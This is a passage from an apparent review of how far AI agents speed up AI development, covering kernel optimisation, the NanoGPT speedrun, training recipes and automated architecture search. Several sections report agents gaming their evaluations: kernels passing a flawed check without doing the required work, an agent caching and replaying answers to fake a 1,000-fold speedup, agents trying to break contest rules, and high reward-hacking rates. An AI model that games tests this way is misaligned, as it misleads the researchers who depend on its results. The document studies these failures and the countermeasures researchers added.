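Loose correctness checks are a more serious problem because they can let through fast kernels that give wrong answers. Younesian and colleagues tested their agents' kernels on input sizes the agents hadn't seen. Kernels that improved existing code usually still worked, but those written from scratch gave correct results in only about 60 to 90% of cases, depending on the agent. Many of these relied on the exact sizes in the examples.

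Zhang and colleagues re-examined solutions that had already passed their tests and rejected 28 for wrong outputs, crashes or similar faults. At Amazon, one kernel passed the official check on every input size but failed on unusually large values. Qu and colleagues discarded it and temporarily accepted a correct version that ran at about half the baseline's speed. Even careful tests like these could miss a rounding error that builds up slowly, like the one Qiu and Yao traced in FlashAttention.

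Agents can also produce false gains by exploiting flaws in the test. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used evolutionary search to write kernels, and Sakana reported very large speedups. Outside programmers soon discovered that a flaw in the testing code had let some kernels pass without doing the required work. Sakana acknowledged the mistake and revised its results. Its researchers later released robust-kbench, a benchmark with stronger checks against such cheating.

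More capable agents still do this. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, some early kernels appeared to be over 1,000 times as fast as the reference. The test used the same inputs on every run, so the agent had saved its first answer and returned it again. Luo and colleagues then banned such tricks in every agent's instructions.

Flawed test data can produce impossibly high results. An early version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark asked for the shortest routes through a network, but so many connections had zero length that every correct distance was zero. Four models detected this and produced results 24 to 78 times above the hardware limit. After the researchers replaced the data with measured internet delays, no solution to that problem exceeded the limit.

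These errors are common enough to distort whole studies. Hari and colleagues found that without their checks for cheating, they would have reported speedups up to 1.9 times too high. They use the hardware limit to flag suspiciously fast kernels. A flagged kernel still needs a closer look, because a legitimate change of algorithm can also beat the limit calculated for the original algorithm.

### Why this layer benefits most

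Despite these problems, kernels suit agents better than almost any other part of AI development. The existing code provides correct answers for any new input, so researchers can add tests whenever they find a weakness. Most kernels run in a few thousandths of a second or less, so an agent can try a risky change and, if it makes things worse, return to the earlier version having lost little time.

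An accident during Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed how much agents depend on measurement. A GPU stopped working, and 27 sessions ran entirely without a GPU before anybody noticed. The agents checked their code on an ordinary processor instead, and 23 of the sessions still produced kernels that passed the final tests, but the agents had to guess which version would be fastest. On one matrix program, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 82% of the hardware limit without a GPU and 450% with one.

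Small gains are also easy to use. If a new kernel gives the same output 3% faster, engineers can install it without changing the model or understanding every detail of the code. The median kernel in Amazon's system was about 7,000 lines long, and agents produced kernels faster than people could check them by hand, so the company relied on automatic tests.

New hardware creates more of this work. Each recent generation of NVIDIA chips has needed a new version of FlashAttention, with a reported speedup of 1.5 to 2 times over the previous version. Expert teams spent months on each one. Agents could shorten the time companies spend running new chips with software designed for old ones.

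On any given chip, though, the returns fall quickly. In Amazon's search, the first 2% of the kernels tested delivered 81% of the total gain. Over a thousand agents ran at once, but adding more didn't necessarily speed up the rest of the search, because they shared a limited number of GPUs for testing. Qu and colleagues concluded that the rate of reliable measurements limited the search.

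## How far AI agents improve the training recipe

Improvements to the training recipe are harder to measure than kernel speedups. Each test takes a training run, and two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses because they start from different random parameters. Agents that work on recipes therefore get fewer measurements on the same budget, and they must determine whether a small gain comes from the recipe or from chance.

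Much of the public evidence comes from a contest to train one small language model as fast as possible. People had been competing for over a year before agents joined, so researchers can compare the agents' results with theirs.

### Two years of the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, contestants compete to train a language model in the shortest time on eight H100 GPUs. They train it on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. The contest started from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, but contestants may change the architecture, optimiser, settings and low-level code. A record can therefore come from a better recipe, faster code or both.

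METR examined the contest in April 2026. By then, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. With help from Claude Code, a METR researcher read the code behind each record and rated how deep the idea was. "Breakthrough" ideas were new research that others adopted widely, such as Muon, the optimiser that updates a whole matrix at once. "Deep" ideas were new or came from another area in a non-obvious way, such as feeding each layer an extra learned vector for pairs of neighbouring tokens. "Moderate" changes, such as increasing the batch size in three stages, needed expertise. "Shallow" changes included installing a newer version of PyTorch.

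Shallow and moderate changes together gave a speedup of about 21 times. Since speedups multiply, the deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only about another 1.5 times. METR also classified the records by where their ideas came from:

| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Taken directly from a paper or library | FlashAttention-3 | 6.7× |
| Adapted | An existing idea with significant changes | Skip connections borrowed from U-Net, an image network | 3.0× |
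| Invented | The main idea began in the speedrun | Muon | 1.6× |

Inventions make up a small share of the records partly because contestants started with an old program that they could improve using published research. They set most of the first 20 records this way, and Muon was the only invention among those 20. A third of the later records were inventions, because contestants had fewer published ideas left to use.

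The official history credits four records jointly to an AI agent and a person. Hiverge improved the distributed training code and the gates on some of the network's skip connections. Locus merged several operations into one kernel, and Aster improved how a kernel reads memory. Station raised the minimum learning rate and added a training stage with short texts. Only Station's record is clearly a recipe improvement, since Locus and Aster did performance engineering and Hiverge did some of both.

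Station also found a bug that people had missed for months. The compiled code ignored the program's window_size setting, so changing it had no effect. Finding the bug required no new theory, only checking whether the code did what it appeared to do.

METR rated all four records shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. Four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. If a third of recent records are inventions, four records picked at random will include no invention (2/3)⁴ of the time, or about 20%. The history also leaves out failed attempts, the agents' computing costs and how much people guided them. All four agents were specialised systems built by teams for this kind of work, so the records are even weaker evidence about ordinary coding agents.

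### What a 1% gain costs

As recently as 2025, researchers were still studying whether agents could repeat speedrun records, an easier task than setting them. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark tested whether agents could reproduce each improvement behind the 21 records that existed that May, with hints that ranged from brief to detailed. Agents struggled even with the detailed hints, so most of their difficulty at that time was in implementing known ideas.

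In July 2026 METR tested agents on new improvements and compared their cost with that of human work. Let H(x) be the improvement that x dollars of human labour buys, and A(x) the improvement an agent makes for the same money, including its GPUs. METR calls the budget x* at which

A(x*) = H(x*)

the agent's expenditure horizon. An agent is better value than a person below this budget and worse value above it. The measure assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. If an agent can only find certain kinds of improvement, running it twice as long won't produce twice the gain.

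METR estimated the human effort by interviewing two of the contest's most prolific contributors. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed, and one contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, corrected for the model's tendency to guess too low, and settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $2,500 per 1%. The figure leaves out GPU costs, which were modest, and the work of outside researchers whose papers the contestants used.

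METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. The agents had 32 H100s for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have improved the record by about 4%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

The agents' own logs made the gains look larger than they were. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, and if someone tests 650 equally good recipes once each, the best score will be about three standard deviations above average by chance. METR dealt with this by rerunning each promising solution more than 40 times.

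Some of the remaining gains were also of little use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Opus's best idea was to shorten the training schedule and give the final stage, which uses long texts, a larger share of the steps. This reached the target about 60 steps sooner. The maintainer's favorite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, but that is performance engineering. The maintainer rejected changes tailored to the exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", which would be less useful for other models.

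The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labour. If people need only $1,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR's setup probably wasted money, since experiments took up 70 to 90% of most budgets, but METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the final speedups much. The results suggest that by mid-2026, an agent working alone could find one or two ordinary improvements to a program that people had already tuned for two years.

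The starting point also affects whether an agent's gains count as discoveries. METR started some agents from record 12, when training still took five minutes, and found signs that they had seen later records in their training data. If so, they recalled those gains rather than discovering them. The agents that started from record 78 seem to have been unaware of later records, so METR counts their improvements as real but small discoveries.

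### From 40 seconds to 7

The speedrun record kept falling after METR's study and was 39.9 seconds by October 2026. On October 28, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds. That is nearly six times as fast as the previous record, and a larger improvement than all the others since 2025 combined.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Counting which tokens follow each run is one of the oldest ways to predict text. Brunborg's program looks up n-gram information and gives it to the network as hints, so the network presumably has less to learn. Contestants had already used extra vectors for pairs of tokens, and retrieval is a familiar technique, so the method seems adapted rather than invented. Brunborg presents the record as a personal result, though coding agents could still have helped write the program.

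The jump shows the risk of extrapolating from small gains. Of 29 consecutive earlier records that Brunborg lists, 25 cut the time by less than 3%. Reducing the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in steps of 1% would take about 178 steps. At METR's rate of $2,500 per step, that would cost nearly $450,000, but METR values all the human work on the contest up to April 2026 at about $250,000. METR had warned that its rate applied only to improvements near the current record and suited problems where progress is regular.

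Searching close to an existing design can miss larger gains. METR's agents spent thousands of dollars adjusting schedules and attention windows and gained at most 1.5%, while changing what information the model receives could apparently have gained far more. Human contestants had also missed this for two years, so the oversight reflects the contest as much as the agents.

The hints may do little for larger models. A model with billions of parameters, trained on trillions of tokens, learns common word sequences anyway and doesn't need to finish training in seconds. Brunborg's result is a very large gain on a 124-million-parameter benchmark, but it would take a test on a much larger model to show whether it is a general compute multiplier.

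### Longer runs on the optimiser track

Another track of the speedrun shows the effect of recipe changes more clearly. It fixes the model, the data and the architecture, and contestants change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate and the starting parameters. The winner reaches a loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps. Each step uses the same amount of data, but compute is not fixed, so an optimiser is not penalised for doing extra arithmetic on each step.

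Prime Intellect had two agents work on this track for two weeks. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 training runs, which used 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, produced a recipe that needed 2,930 training steps, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, produced one that needed 2,950. Both beat the human record of 2,990, Claude by 2%.

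The agents relied heavily on other contestants' work. They could read proposals on the contest's public website, and both of their best recipes used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that someone else had just posted there. Claude found it only after people had restarted the agent, because neither agent reliably checked for new proposals during a run. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or concentrating too much on one method. In one session, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and the agents proposed plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

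The agents could find, tune and combine optimisers, but they were less good at testing unfamiliar ones fairly. They often adjusted a new optimiser's special settings without first retuning the learning rate, and so rejected some ideas that may have been good. Wen and colleagues found the same mistake in human comparisons of optimisers.

By August the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect then ran a larger experiment, with 153 runs across 18 models and no internet access. Each run had eight H200s, and the best run lasted nearly nine days. The agents started from an ordinary Muon recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and their only information about better recipes was that one existed. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which is 82% of the way from the baseline to the human record. Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920 and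 GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3,042. GPT-5.5, one of the models from the May experiment, reached only 3,234 without access to other people's proposals.

That is a rapid improvement in agents' ability to develop a recipe on their own. But the agents didn't advance the state of the art, since Fable 5 stopped 126 steps short of the human record. Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ones. Some were probably in the models' training data, and the agents may have worked out others from related ideas. Without access to that data, nobody can tell how much the agents retrieved from it.

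Almost every model had similar ideas, so most of the difference came from how well they tested them. To claim a record, an agent had to train a recipe eight times and achieve an average loss below 3.27859, a margin of 0.00141 below the target. The average of n runs has a standard error of

σ/√n,

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. Prime Intellect says that a recipe has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, which implies that σ is about 0.0013. An agent that tests a recipe once can't reliably detect an improvement smaller than that.

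Weaker models rejected whole families of methods after one run, or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful method this way. Stronger models ran three tests when a result was borderline, and repeated old experiments after the recipe had changed. In 42 runs, agents discovered that the loss varies slightly even with identical starting parameters, because GPUs don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between different random starting parameters, so agents could compare two recipes from the same starting parameters and detect smaller gains without using more compute.

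When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that had each made the model worse but might improve it together. One late retest saved 31 steps. This is a small counterexample to the argument that agents reject anything that starts out worse, although these ideas only needed to be combined with another change, not developed for years.

Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one after a day, which somewhat favours the models. By then, two runs of the same model could differ by about 54 steps, so the 10-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, means little, but Fable 5's lead of 194 steps over Opus 5 is harder to explain by luck.

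Agents scored lower on NanoGPT-Bench, a benchmark from the company Intology that Prime Intellect cites. With about 2.7 days on eight H100s and no internet, they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The two benchmarks differ in their time limits and starting points, so the gap between 10% and 82% doesn't measure how much the models improved.

### Tuning a run or changing how the model learns

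The speedrun covers only the pretraining of a small model. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten research projects that cover many other parts of training. In one project, a language model learns to write code from examples, and in another, a model learns to solve a puzzle by reinforcement learning. Other projects involve making a model forget information or removing some of its parameters to save memory.

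An agent had four hours on one B300 GPU to improve each project's method. It could run a quick test any number of times but had no access to the final score. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and compared the result with that of the original code under the same limit. The agent therefore had to predict the results of a longer run from short experiments, as human researchers do.

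The ten projects measure success in different units, so Chi and colleagues converted each result to a common scale. The original method scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. For a result better than the original,

score = 0.1 + 0.9p,

where p is the share of the distance from the original to perfection that the agent closed. Six systems, at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts and averaged 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which corresponds to about a sixth of the distance. In 124 attempts, the result was worse than the original or there was no working model at all.

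These scores understate how well the agents did, because the "perfect" results are often impossible to achieve. On the task of removing parameters from a language model, for example, a perfect result means predicting every token of ordinary text with complete certainty, which no model can do. The scores are better for comparing agents than for judging how much improvement is still possible.

A language model sorted the changes in each submission into those that altered how a run proceeds, such as its length or learning rate, and those that altered how the model being trained learns, such as the loss or the update rule. Of the 263 submissions with changes it could classify, 141 only adjusted the run and averaged 0.126, barely above the original methods. The 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226.

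Part of this gap came from the puzzle task, where some agents went from solving 17% of the puzzles to all of them. Without that task, the averages were 0.128 and 0.182. Chi and colleagues also point out that stronger systems changed the learning more often, so the systems' greater skill may explain some of the remaining gap. Even so, nearly half the submissions went beyond adjusting settings, and that share rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 64% at the highest.

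The successful changes relied on established methods. In the puzzle task, the original code used reinforcement learning. Agents instead generated puzzles, computed the best move at every step, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This clever change made the recipe much better for this task, but it requires a program that can already solve the puzzle. Nobody has such a program for most of the work people want AI to do, so the change probably wouldn't help with open-ended tasks.

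Another project combines 72 trained versions of an image model by averaging their parameters. One agent first rebuilt the test to take 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, which let it run hundreds of experiments on how to choose the average rather than a few. The best result on this task raised accuracy only from 68.6% to 70.1%, but the faster test shows how performance engineering can help with research.

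On a task that involved removing parameters from a model, one agent reduced perplexity from 53.4 to about 13. The original method removes parameters once, and the agent added two rounds of training in which the smaller model was trained to imitate the full one. The agent kept to the 12-hour limit that applied to both methods, but its version used far more compute, so the improvement is not evidence of a compute multiplier.

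The models in AI4AI-Bench have up to about 7 billion parameters, many times more than those in the speedrun. But Chi and colleagues scored each change only on the model it was written for, so the benchmark can't show which changes would also work on larger models.

### Improving the agent instead of the model

Agents can also improve the program that guides their own research. That program controls how the language model proposes experiments, remembers results and chooses what to do next. The company Weco built AIDE², which repeatedly rewrites a research agent and keeps versions that do better on a set of tasks. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the resulting agents on four benchmarks that AIDE² had not used, including one on weather forecasting. The best new agent matched or beat a strong human-designed agent on all four.

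The new agents also did less reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing what the task intended. On a separate group of tasks, the rate fell from 55% to 32% during the process, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent. This was a side effect, since AIDE² had no instruction to reduce reward hacking. The final rate is still high for an agent that runs experiments unsupervised.

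Srikanth and colleagues call this loop recursive self-improvement, but it is a limited kind. It improves how an agent does research, which may help the agent find better recipes, but it doesn't by itself lower any model's loss at fixed compute. People supplied the tasks that decided which versions survived, and they set the standard that the best version matched. The success on weather forecasting is the most interesting evidence because it makes it less likely that AIDE² merely fitted its agents to familiar tasks.

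### Do the gains hold in larger models?

Muon began in the nanogpt speedrun, and companies later used it to train models as large as Kimi K2. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months* compared the speedrun to a hobbyist finding better ways to grow *E. coli* and thought it unlikely to make large AI systems more efficient, which is too pessimistic about the contest as a whole. But Muon is the speedrun's only clear success at that scale, and people, not AI agents, invented it.

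Nanochat, Karpathy's small chatbot project, provides a test at an intermediate size. Its *Leaderboard* records how long eight H100s take to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on a combined score from 22 tests. OpenAI needed a week and about $43,000 to train that GPT-2 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat its score in 3.04 hours for about $73, according to a post quoted in Willison (2026). Karpathy said many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun's code, so at least some of the contestants' ideas work in a larger model that has to do more than reach a target loss.

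Karpathy's agent experiment of March 2026, autoresearch, passed a similar test, because the changes the agent found on a small model still gave the 11% saving on a larger one. This is better evidence than most speedrun records, although the larger model was still tiny by commercial standards. Karpathy supplied the training file, the score and the instructions. The agent could change anything in the file, including the architecture and the optimiser, and each trial run lasted five minutes.

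Much of the gain may not have required a language model. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which autoresearch's edits behaved like a search for better settings and performed worse than CMA-ES and TPE, two older methods that choose settings automatically without a language model. Those methods need a person to list the settings in advance, while an agent can also fix bugs or write new components. But if agents mostly adjust numbers, a company could get similar gains more cheaply with the older methods.

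The largest example comes from Recursive, a company that wants to build AI that improves itself. Its system, the Eureka Machine, proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to choose the next experiments. After trying it on a set of test problems, the company used it to build Flint, a mixture-of-experts coding model that runs on a laptop and was released in October 2026. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says a small team of people and agents built the model from scratch in under four months, and that the Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part.

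The architecture search began with a design with 35 billion parameters that used 3 billion per token. The Eureka Machine tried different numbers and sizes of experts and chose a design with 40 billion parameters that uses only 2.5 billion per token, which makes it faster to run. The search stayed within a known type of network. After training, the system compressed the model by storing its parameters in fewer bits. More surprisingly, it also cut the output layer to 4 bits, although engineers normally keep that layer at higher precision. To recover the lost accuracy, it trained the compressed model to imitate the full one, using answers that the compressed model had written in advance. This took nearly half as many training steps as the company's usual method, and the final version scored within 0.7 points of the original across the company's tests.

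The compression recipe adapts a standard technique, training a model to imitate a larger or more precise one. But it worked on a complete 40-billion-parameter model that people can download, which is a far more substantial result than a speedrun record. Recursive says Flint is better at coding tasks than any other mixture-of-experts model with fewer than 50 billion parameters. By the company's figures, it also rivals ordinary models with 25 to 40 billion parameters and runs over five times as fast.

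It is harder to tell how much of this success is due to the agents. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, gives them more credit than Recursive does, which says only that the Eureka Machine "helped develop" the parts. Much of Flint's speed also comes from its small number of active parameters and from new kernels, and the kernels are performance engineering. Recursive compares Flint with other companies' models, which had different data, budgets and staff. A fairer test of the Eureka Machine would compare Flint with a second model that the same team built with the same compute and ordinary coding agents.

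## Whether AI systems have found new learning algorithms or architectures

Automated systems were designing parts of neural networks for years before coding agents existed, and some of those parts are now in everyday use. Four questions help in judging how much of a discovery is due to the machine and how much it matters:

1. Who decided what the system could search through?
2. How close is the result to earlier work?
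3. Did it still work at a larger scale?
4. Does a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) use it?

### Searches before coding agents

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to design others, a method called neural architecture search. The designer network chose the settings for each layer from a fixed list, so the search could only find combinations of those settings. A program trained each resulting network to recognise small images, and that network's accuracy served as the reward for improving the next design. The search went through 12,800 networks.

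Narrow searches like this have still produced parts that people use. In 2017 Google ran an automated search for activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its intermediate numbers, and chose x · sigmoid(βx). Many large language models now use it, including Meta's Llama family. Others had already proposed the β = 1 version, so the search mainly drew attention to it. Google's 2021 Primer search started from the Transformer and found that squaring a common activation function reduced the compute needed for training. NVIDIA later used the squared version in its Nemotron models.

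Google's AutoML-Zero (2020) relied on far fewer human-designed components than earlier searches. It used evolution to build whole learning programs out of basic mathematical operations, starting from empty programs. The search rediscovered a small neural network trained by gradient descent, along with a few known refinements. This was remarkable given the starting point, but the tasks were tiny and the main techniques it found were decades old.

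For Lion, an optimiser from 2023, Google researchers started the evolution from AdamW instead. They then simplified the winning program by hand. Lion mixes the current gradient g with a running average m of earlier gradients, and keeps only the sign of the result:

u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g).

Lion is a sign-based optimiser, so it moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down, apart from a small separate pull towards zero. It stores one running average where AdamW stores two, which saves memory. Sign-based optimisers already existed, and Lion's main novelty is using different mixing rates for the step and the stored average. Google used it in a system that predicts clicks on search adverts, and MosaicML trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with it, but it has not displaced AdamW.

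### ASI-Arch and its 105 designs

Language models made a wider search practical because they can write code that is likely to run. The best-known early attempt was ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. The paper's first version, titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, reported 106 new designs, and the revised version reports 105.

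All the designs use linear attention. An ordinary Transformer stores information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text. Linear attention compresses the text into a memory of fixed size, which takes less compute but loses detail. People chose to work on linear attention, picked DeltaNet as the starting design, and supplied notes on about 100 papers. The language models could rewrite the layer's code freely, provided that it wasn't too slow and didn't use later tokens to predict earlier ones. A candidate's score gave equal weight to its loss, its benchmark results and a rating from another language model.

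The system tested 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 with 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They trained only five with 1.3 billion parameters. The best of the five averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, a strong human design. The weakest of the five beat DeltaNet by less than 0.1 points.

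Some early readers suspected that the winning designs were about as good as the others and had scored higher by chance, and the results partly support this. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.6 points below it in the same comparison, mostly because of a 6.6-point drop on one test of yes-or-no questions. If a single test can move the average that much, a one-point lead is weak evidence. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that architecture comparisons with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens are often "dominated by noise and randomness", and Xu and colleagues used only 15 billion tokens.

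The five designs also trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet. Every model trained on the same amount of data but not with the same compute, so the results can't establish a compute multiplier.

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly as the system ran more experiments. The count would grow this way whenever a steady share of candidates passed the test, even if the designs weren't improving. A more encouraging result is that rules drawn from the best designs improved three other types of network by 0.1 to 2.1 points at 340 million parameters.

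A language model classified the ideas by origin and labelled only 10% original. It traced 52% to published papers and 38% to the system's earlier experiments. In the 105 successful designs, it labelled only 6.6% of the ideas original. Those designs mostly combine known parts, such as gates and short convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also reports 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, apparently from the same search, so it shouldn't count as a second success.

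### One discovery in detail

A better-controlled case appeared in October 2026. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra the backgrounds of specialists in different sciences. The agents had 80 rounds to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent linear attention design. They could change how its memory stores, updates and retrieves information, but the rest of the network stayed fixed. The agents produced a new design called Context-First DeltaNet.

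Networks in the DeltaNet family keep their memory in a matrix S. Each token produces a key k, which acts as an address, and a value v, the content to store there. The memory's current guess for the value is Sk. The network corrects part of the error:

S′ = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

To retrieve something later, it multiplies the matrix by a query q. A query close to k returns something close to v.

Context-First DeltaNet adds a vector c that contributes the same information to every query. The guess becomes c + Sk, much as a straight line y = ax + b has a slope and an intercept. The vector corrects its share of the error first, and the matrix then corrects part of what is left. Without the gates and some rescaling, the rule is roughly

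c′ = c + α(v − c − Sk)

S′ = S + β(v − c′ − Sk)kᵀ.

Suppose one component of the guess is 8 too low, α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and k has length one. The vector moves by 2, which leaves an error of 6, and the matrix then corrects 3. If the matrix went first, it would correct 4 and the vector would correct 1. The guess for this key improves by 5 either way, but the order matters for later queries, because a change to the vector affects all of them, while a change to the matrix mainly affects those that resemble k.

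The agents settled on this order after trying the opposite one. One agent added the vector, building on a paper by human researchers from earlier in 2026 that had added an intercept to a similar memory. Other agents refined the design, and one version updated the matrix first. That version predicted text better but was worse at reasoning and retrieval. Another agent used this result to work out which memory should learn first, and reversed the order.

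The intercept had a direct precedent, and statisticians have long fitted one part of a model first and then another part to the remaining error. Fitting these two memories this way seems to be new to the field, but it is a small step.

Liu and colleagues gave every design equal compute, which makes their comparison fairer than ASI-Arch's. With 1.3 billion parameters, the new design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category. The gains are modest, and some shrank as the models grew:

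| Measure | Gain at 150 million parameters | Gain at 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 3.1% lower | 1.9% lower |
| Common-sense reasoning | −0.3 points | +1.9 points |
| Finding facts hidden in long texts | +4.0 points | +0.4 points |

The reasoning gain looks large partly because Gated DeltaNet-2 did badly on those tests. Kimi Delta Attention, an older design, scored within 0.6 points of the new design. The search also seems to have overfitted to its own quick tests. Scores on its shortened retrieval test rose from 29% to 50%, but scores on the full test rose only from 26% to 30%.

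How the agents worked together may have mattered as much as the model. The best design scored 1.04 on the search's combined measure, on which Gated DeltaNet-2 scores zero. Without the specialist backgrounds, the agents reached 0.54 and stopped improving after round 22. Each setup ran only once, so luck may explain part of the difference.

The design is too recent for its absence from commercial models to mean much. It could plausibly reach them, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi Delta Attention and built it into a 48-billion-parameter model.

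### Rearranging known layers

Other agent searches have stayed closer to the original menu approach. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Meta had 11 agents spend 24 hours combining existing kinds of layer. They tested small models first, then trained the best designs at 1 billion parameters. One design improved accuracy by 2.4% over Llama 3.2. Another, which mixes Transformer and Mamba layers, improved it by 3.8%.

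A search can find much of this improvement without language-model agents. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) also tested combinations of layers at a small scale and enlarged the best. It improved accuracy by up to about 2% over Llama 3.2 and earlier designs, though Llama 3.2 dates from 2024 and is fairly easy to beat. When Pepe and colleagues asked agents to write new attention mechanisms, the mechanisms came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs on two long-text tests but did not beat them.

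Agents can now define the search space too. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs the starting network and the set of possible changes to it, and an ordinary search algorithm explores them. People still choose the task and how to score the results.

The clearest recent use of such a search in a finished product is Flint, Recursive's laptop coding model, which is well below the frontier.

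### DiscoRL: a learning rule without a formula

DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, changes how a network learns instead of how its layers are arranged. Its learning rule is itself a neural network, which the researchers trained on the experience of many game-playing programs rather than producing it with a coding agent. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published the work in *Nature* and summarise it in *disco rl*.

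A reinforcement learning rule turns a player's actions and rewards into changes to its parameters. People normally write the rule as a formula. In DiscoRL, a "meta-network" with parameters η defines the loss L that the player tries to reduce. One update of the player's parameters θ is roughly

θ′ = θ − a∇L(θ; η),

where a is the step size. If J(θ′) measures how well the updated player performs, the chain rule gives the effect of changing the learning rule:

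dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′)(dθ′/dη).

The researchers used this "meta-gradient" to adjust η until the players learned better. The meta-network started with random parameters, so its rule was useless at first.

The players also made extra predictions that nobody had given a meaning, so training could determine what was worth predicting. Some of these came to indicate that large rewards were ahead, and others indicated how varied the player's future actions would be. This is more open-ended than choosing from a fixed list of options. People still chose the games and the overall structure, which included a conventional estimate of how valuable each action is.

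Several of the same researchers had already worked on learned update rules in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). The newer work was much larger. Its first rule reached its best version after about 34 billion steps of play across 57 Atari games, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller follow-up study.

The rule that DiscoRL learned from Atari games also worked on unfamiliar sets of games and for agents with far more parameters and data than those used in its training. DiscoRL learned a second rule, Disco103, from 103 environments. Oh and colleagues found that training on more, and more varied, environments produced better rules.

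*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), an independent audit, compared Disco103 with standard methods on small tasks and found a less consistent advantage. Disco103 scored 0.94 in a ball-catching game that never resets, against 0.77 for DQN, a well-known method from the 2010s. On a tracking task, DQN scored higher, with 0.96 against 0.73. Disco103 appeared to adapt much faster when a game's controls were reversed, but this advantage disappeared when both methods could store the same amount of past experience.

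Developers still mostly use human-written learning rules such as PPO and GRPO to train large language models to reason, and none has announced a frontier model trained with DiscoRL. One likely obstacle is that computing meta-gradients already took a lot of compute for game-playing networks, which are far smaller than a frontier model.

### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 4³ = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7² = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

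People supplied the mathematical problem and a minimal program. AlphaEvolve then made 15 successive changes to the program, including to its optimiser, loss and starting values, and the improved program found a new method. Google DeepMind presented the result as an improvement on Strassen's method, the best previously known in this setting.

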